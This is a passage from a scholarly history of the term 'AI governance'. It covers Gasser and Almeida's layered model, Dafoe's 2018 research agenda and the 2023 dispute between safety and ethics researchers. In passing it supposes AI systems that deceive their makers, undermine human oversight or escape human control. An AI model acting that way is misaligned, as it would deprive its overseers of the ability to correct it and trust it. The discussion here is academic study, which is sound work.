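Gasser and Almeida expected people to develop these instruments at different times. In the near term, proposals could concentrate on standards and principles for algorithms. In the medium and long term, states could pass specific laws for mature applications. Some measures would be worth considering only if an application posed substantial and concrete risks.

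Events have roughly followed this order. Gasser's later chapter describes several hundred sets of ethical principles, followed by hundreds of legislative and regulatory measures. By the time Gasser published *Governing AI With Intelligence* in 2024, the European Union had approved its AI Act, the most comprehensive of these measures.

The article itself contained an exception, however, in the GDPR, which the EU had already adopted. Gasser and Almeida described it as offering a limited "right to explanation" of automated decisions, though the article they cited for this, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, has a title beginning "Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist". Standards can also follow legislation. In *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), laws set the basic principles, and standards and assessment procedures then put them into effect.

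Sigfrids and colleagues (2022), in *How Should Public Administrations Foster the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot predict a technology's effects until people use it widely. A state that waits for applications to mature before legislating will know more when it acts, but some people will have suffered harm in the meantime.

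In the absence of an international legal framework for AI, Gasser and Almeida proposed a global oversight body to curate shared principles and emerging norms. It could be a multistakeholder committee, in which governments, companies, academics and civil society groups take part. Gasser and Almeida gave the idea one sentence and did not discuss the committee's members, powers or funding.

No single body has taken on that role. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel and a "Global Dialogue" on AI governance, and the Council of Europe has finalised a treaty. In *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) complain that the UN calls for "multistakeholder AI governance" without specifying what this means in practice. The comparison with the internet is also weakened by a difference they describe: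 the internet's protocols are open standards, whereas a few companies' proprietary models dominate the corresponding part of AI. A committee can look after a shared protocol more easily than one company's product.

### An insurance premium in all three layers

Gasser and Almeida illustrated the ethical layer with an AI application that analyses an insurer's data and charges a group of people higher premiums because of variables such as gender or age. They wrote that such an application would violate the principle of equal or fair treatment. They used the example only for the ethical layer, but it is also relevant to the other two.

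In the technical layer, engineers would examine which data the model uses. Deleting gender from the data might not be enough, because the model could infer it from a customer's occupation or type of car. The engineers would also keep records that let an auditor test for such inference, and find a way to explain the price to the customer.

The ethical layer concerns whether the higher price is wrong. Gasser and Almeida treated that as settled, but an insurer could reply that it is fair to charge people according to their expected cost. If drivers aged twenty have more accidents than drivers aged fifty, a single price makes the older group pay for the younger. But when prices depend on age, a careful driver of twenty, who cannot choose to be older, pays for the accidents of careless drivers the same age.

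In the social and legal layer, a legislature could settle the dispute by forbidding insurers to use gender while allowing them to use age. It could also decide which regulator inspects pricing models and how a customer can appeal.

### Whether the layers separate

A made-up example, not from Gasser and Almeida's article, shows how hard it is to separate the technical work from the ethical choice. An insurer covers two groups of 100 people. Next year, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will make a claim. A model flags likely claimants for a higher premium. In both groups, it flags 80 per cent of the people who will claim and 20 per cent of those who will not.

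| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will claim | 50 | 20 |
| Claimants flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Non-claimants flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

An engineer could call the model fair because it has the same error rates in both groups. A customer in group B could call it unfair because half the flags in that group are wrong, compared with a fifth in group A. The gap comes from the different proportions of claimants in the two groups. The ratio of right flags to wrong ones is the ratio of claimants to non-claimants, multiplied by the ratio of the rates at which the model flags them. That gives 50/50 × 80/20 = 4 in group A and 20/80 × 80/20 = 1 in group B.

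Suppose the engineer then improves the model for group B, so that it still catches 16 claimants but wrongly flags only 4 of the 80 non-claimants. A flag is now right 80 per cent of the time in both groups. But a person who will not claim has a 20 per cent chance of a wrong flag in group A and only 5 per cent in group B. As long as the groups claim at different rates and the model wrongly flags some people, the engineer cannot make both the error rates and the reliability of a flag equal across the groups.

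The technical layer's principles include fairness, but engineers cannot apply it until somebody decides which kind of fairness the insurer owes its customers. That decision belongs higher up, in the ethical layer or in legislation. In *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), a more recent layered design, developers and operators similarly share the setting of fairness thresholds with review boards and panels of affected people. Sabbah and Uziel found the same difficulty in their own framework, conceding that a rule about fair outcomes in their social layer may require changes to the training data for models in the layer below.

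Gasser and Almeida could reasonably reply that they offered the model as a "helpful heuristic", described its layers as interacting, and expected people to combine instruments within and across them. An engineer who needs an ethical decision before choosing a measure of fairness is an example of such interaction. But Gasser and Almeida had introduced modularity to reduce the number of connections that anyone has to analyse, and an analysis of fairness still has to cover the connections among all three layers. The model therefore works better for sorting instruments than for dividing up problems. A regulator can use it to check whether standards, principles and statutes are all in place, but not to decide which should prevail when they conflict.

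### Later versions

By late November 2025, the citation index Web of Science listed 160 citations of Gasser and Almeida's paper. Several later writers kept the idea of layers but changed the layers, tending to drop the separate ethical one.

Some of these changes came from writers who wanted a model that companies could use. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses* (2020), Schneider, Abraham and colleagues found that few works on AI governance addressed companies, and divided the subject into the governance of data, machine learning models and AI systems. Mäntymäki and colleagues, at the University of Turku, report Gasser and Almeida's layers accurately but replace them with the environment, the organisation and the AI system. The environment covers both law and ethical principles, along with pressure from investors and other stakeholders. The organisation translates these demands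 into its own strategy and values, and developers then apply them to each system. The Turku researchers worked with companies and tested their model at a large Finnish financial firm. Sigfrids and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had empirically tested Gasser and Almeida's model or the similar frameworks they reviewed.

Sabbah and Uziel also based their layers on a model of the internet, but they used the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's, which in 2000 divided internet activity into infrastructure, logical and content layers. Their infrastructure layer for AI contains chips and data centres, the logical layer contains models and software, and the social layer covers people and institutions using AI applications. They mention Gasser's ethical layer but do not adopt it, because they think their simpler division better matches how AI companies operate. Their model sorts the activities that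 governance instruments affect, whereas Gasser and Almeida's sorts the instruments themselves. Sabbah and Uziel can therefore place California's law on frontier developers in the logical layer and the EU's rules on high-risk applications mainly in the social layer.

In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) mistakenly credit Gasser and Almeida with five layers: technical, responsibility, regulation, public policy and collaborative. Only the technical layer keeps its original name, but its contents differ because standards and data management have moved to the public policy layer, which now also combines ethical principles with legislation.

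The five layers come from a 2020 article by Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm, which combined Gasser and Almeida's ideas with those of the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. Leech and colleagues cite that article at the end of their list but name only Gasser and Almeida in the text. The confusion probably came from a review by Sigfrids and colleagues, which credited the layers to Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm as well as Gasser and Almeida. Leech and colleagues cite that review in the same section and describe the layers in nearly the same words.

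## The older usage meets Dafoe's research agenda, 2018 to 2026

Nine months after Gasser and Almeida's article, Allan Dafoe published his research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018). Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and wrote that the field "studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". By "advanced" he meant substantially more capable and dangerous than the systems of 2018, whereas Gasser and Almeida had written only about the narrow systems already in use.

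In the preface, Dafoe explained that the agenda concentrated on extreme risks because its intended readers were scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, including many in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Dafoe described four routes to catastrophe: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and competition so fierce that people sacrifice what they care about to keep up.

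In one scenario from Dafoe's agenda, a leading laboratory concludes that a major effort lasting six to 24 months would give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out beforehand what the laboratory, governments and the public should then do.

The agenda divides this work into three clusters, which Dafoe compared to parts of building a city. The technical landscape covers what AI could do and when, like a builder's knowledge of the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the conflicting aims of companies, states and citizens, like those of developers and residents. AI ideal governance covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate, like a master plan for the city.

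Dafoe paired AI governance with AI safety. Safety deals with the technical side of building AI, and governance with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Dafoe suggested that the two together could cover all the work needed to make AI beneficial, without overlapping. Gasser and Almeida's model, by contrast, includes a technical layer within governance. A method for inspecting an insurer's pricing model would belong to that layer, but under Dafoe's division the method is safety work and only the rule requiring an inspection is governance.

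The two halves of Dafoe's scheme are linked by the cost of safety. If making a system safe adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing it, modest effort may prevent a disaster. If it more than doubles the cost, and whoever finishes first gains great power, every competitor has a reason to neglect safety. Dafoe therefore considered four kinds of international body. The weakest would set safety standards. The second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, the third could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology and develop it on the world's behalf.

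### Which came first

The agenda's cover dates the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. Gasser and Almeida cite a newspaper article of 8 September 2017, so they cannot have finished their manuscript before then. They published before Dafoe, though he may have started writing earlier.

The July date does not establish what Dafoe called the field at the time. On 25 January 2018 Dafoe gave a talk at Stanford, *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), whose abstract also lists three clusters. The third is "AI governance", and the whole subject is "the AI governance problem". Dafoe's undated slides for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NIPS have the same main title and arrangement. The question under "AI Governance" is which global systems could best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. That question reappears almost word for word in the agenda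 under the new heading "AI ideal governance". By August 2018, then, Dafoe had renamed the third cluster and given its old name to the entire field.

The agenda was still "in the works" when Dafoe discussed it in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. "AI strategy research" was another candidate for the name. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 review of terminology by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists a definition of that term that matches Dafoe's definition of AI governance nearly word for word.

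### Two reading lists

Neither text cites the other, and their sources barely overlap. None of Gasser and Almeida's 21 references comes from Dafoe's institute, although two are by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who worked elsewhere in Oxford. Dafoe does not cite Citron, Scherer, Calo or Yeung, the lawyers who had written most directly about governing automated systems. The agenda's list of "Other Overviews" consists of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a set of web pages from the Future of Life Institute.

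Dafoe did draw on some related work. The agenda cites the sociologist Charles Perrow on accidents in complex systems, and a paper on fairness by Moritz Hardt, whose example of unusual names had appeared in the White House report. It also cites a reading list from Gasser's centre at Harvard, but the list is about existential risk.

Dafoe wrote that "scholarly attention to the AI revolution remains negligible". This was wrong about AI in general by 2018, because lawyers had been writing about faulty automated decisions for a decade. It was also doubtful about job loss and inequality, the first two challenges in Dafoe's abstract, since Dafoe cites several economists on automation and tells readers to review an "extensive and active literature" on inequality and government.

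The claim is much better supported for races between states to build advanced AI, ways to verify an agreement to slow down, and institutions to control superhuman systems. Some of the evidence comes from the older literature. Saurwein and colleagues had found no measures against the loss of human control, the White House council thought superintelligence should hardly affect policy, and Calo regarded it as a distraction.

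Dafoe seems to have intended this narrower claim. In a footnote, he acknowledges a "broader conversation on the impacts of AI", most of it not about revolutionary change, and warns that joining it could dilute the field's efforts. But a newcomer who followed the agenda's references would read about the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but not about Colorado's benefits software. That was a loss even for Dafoe's purposes, because he raises the possibility that more intelligent systems will undermine human oversight, and Citron had already described caseworkers approving a computer's mistakes.

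### Attempts to join the two

Money and people connected the groups from the start. GovAI (2018) reported that it and the political scientist Baobao Zhang had worked together on a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance Fund, which also supported Gasser's centre. The grant was much smaller than the £13.3 million that the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder close to effective altruism, had awarded to the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI staff also joined a working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body. Miles Brundage, a researcher at the institute, wrote a doctoral thesis on responsible innovation in AI, and his committee included David Guston and Erik Fisher, two scholars of that subject.

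Dafoe's talks were broader than the agenda. The NIPS slides already listed algorithms for hiring, loans and policing among near-term challenges. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), Dafoe defined governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws, a definition that isn't limited to advanced AI. Dafoe added that good governance is usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Danaher's workshop had judged algorithmic governance by the first two of these. Under "Politics of Algorithms", Dafoe listed privacy, fairness and accountability alongside safety and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend).

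Others argued for the connection explicitly. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned that researchers were splitting into two camps whose problems overlapped. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), thought the labels themselves caused confusion. "Long-term" can refer to more capable systems, longer-lasting effects, more speculative claims or more extreme outcomes, and these do not always go together. Mass surveillance, for example, needs no future breakthrough but could entrench a dictatorship for generations.

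Charlotte Stix and Maas offered a practical solution in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a measure without agreeing why it is right. One group might want independent audits because models discriminate, and another because a future model might deceive its makers, but both can vote for a law that requires them. The disagreement returns when a regulator has money for only one set of tests, since the two groups will want auditors to look for different things.

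Dafoe later called for a field "inclusive to heterogenous motivations and perspectives", as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI. Dafoe argued that pressing problems and extreme future ones may share solutions, and called this "scalable governance". *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, whose chapters began to appear online in 2022, partly put this inclusiveness into practice. Zhang was one of its editors, and it contains chapters by Dafoe and Inga Ulnicane, who had studied how policy documents used the word "governance".

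As the meaning of "AI governance" widened, people concerned with extreme risks began adding adjectives to the term. Maas collected "transformative AI governance", "long-term AI governance" and "longtermist AI governance", and used "advanced AI governance" for the field as a whole. But Maas's proposed definition covers the norms, laws and institutions that affect the research, development and use of both "existing and future AI systems". Only its last part, about helping the world choose a role for advanced AI and navigate the transition, resembles Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

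### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter warned of machines that might outnumber and replace people. It also called for faster work on "AI governance systems", including dedicated regulators, audits, certification and liability for harm, all of which would have been familiar to Scherer or Citron.

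The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but objected to the talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such talk drew attention away from companies already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation to make those companies open about their systems and accountable for the results.

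That July the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023) in *Science*. They argued that technical methods for making a system do what its developers want cannot be enough, because the developers may want the wrong thing or put the system into an unjust institution. They also objected to letting technologists alone decide which risks count. They did not reject safety as a goal, but wanted to study it as STS scholars study any technology, together with the people and organisations around it.

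Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered the charge of distraction by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. That is true in principle, but the critics were worried about limited money and political attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the charge in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. The result counts against distraction among the general public, but funders and legislators, who have budgets to divide, might behave differently.

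Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a complaint in the other direction, a "scoping argument" that calls for justice or inclusion are too general for an engineer to act on. They also say that both communities broadly supported the moratorium of 2023, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the reply from Gebru and colleagues.

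STS scholars have since studied the quarrel itself. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three "sociotechnical imaginaries", or shared visions of a desirable future that guide institutions, using one text from each camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerned with existential risk, calls for international control that could halt development. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate technology, treats regulation as an obstacle. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms, defends a community's right to refuse a harmful system even when it works.

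Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps narrow the options that governments consider, because each tends to present the course of the technology as settled. This conclusion fits DAIR poorly, since Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable. They also use only one text for each camp, so their comparison reveals little about how much people within a camp disagree.

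### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between the safety and ethics communities. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then drew a network linking any two authors who had written a paper together.

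In that network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community, more than chance would produce. Just 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share within one community rose to 90.7 per cent.

Their data also suggest some mixing. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists, so researchers share vocabulary more readily than they share projects. Because the conferences are mainly for computer scientists, the study provides little evidence about lawyers and sociologists, who publish in journals and books. It also does not count work on governance separately.

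A later count shows how quickly the balance changed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the numbers of accepted papers were as follows.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 |

Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers, while ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. This is some evidence that safety did not grow by displacing ethics, although the share of ethics papers at the mainstream conferences had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. The two communities also overlapped little in where they published, with only 63 safety papers appearing at the three conferences devoted to ethics. Work on race grew from 17 papers to 69 but remained a small, steady part of ethics research. Little of it appeared at the conferences where safety researchers mostly publish, even as their presence grew.

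### What the term covers now

Official bodies now use "AI governance" mostly in the wide sense. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Its programme includes human rights, transparency, safety and the needs of poorer countries. The General Assembly limited the dialogue to non-military uses, which leaves out much of international security, the area Dafoe had called potentially the most important part of AI politics.

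The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, is closer to Dafoe's concerns. It covers the most capable general-purpose systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them. But it also covers fraud and effects on employment, and it uses "safety" for all of these topics, including questions that Dafoe would have assigned to governance.

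Sabbah and Uziel's layered framework in Lawfare follows the older tradition, and their "global AI governance" extends to everyday uses such as hiring tools and crime prevention. They also mention two other schemes, one from IBM that separates computing power, data, models, applications and monitoring, and one from the research firm Gartner that includes data management and risk mitigation.

Businesses also use the term in a more practical sense. The IAPP, a professional association that began with privacy officers, has certified "AI governance professionals" since 2024. Candidates study the laws and standards that apply to AI and how an organisation should oversee the systems it develops or buys. In a company, AI governance may mean keeping an inventory of models and checking a supplier's documentation before using its software.
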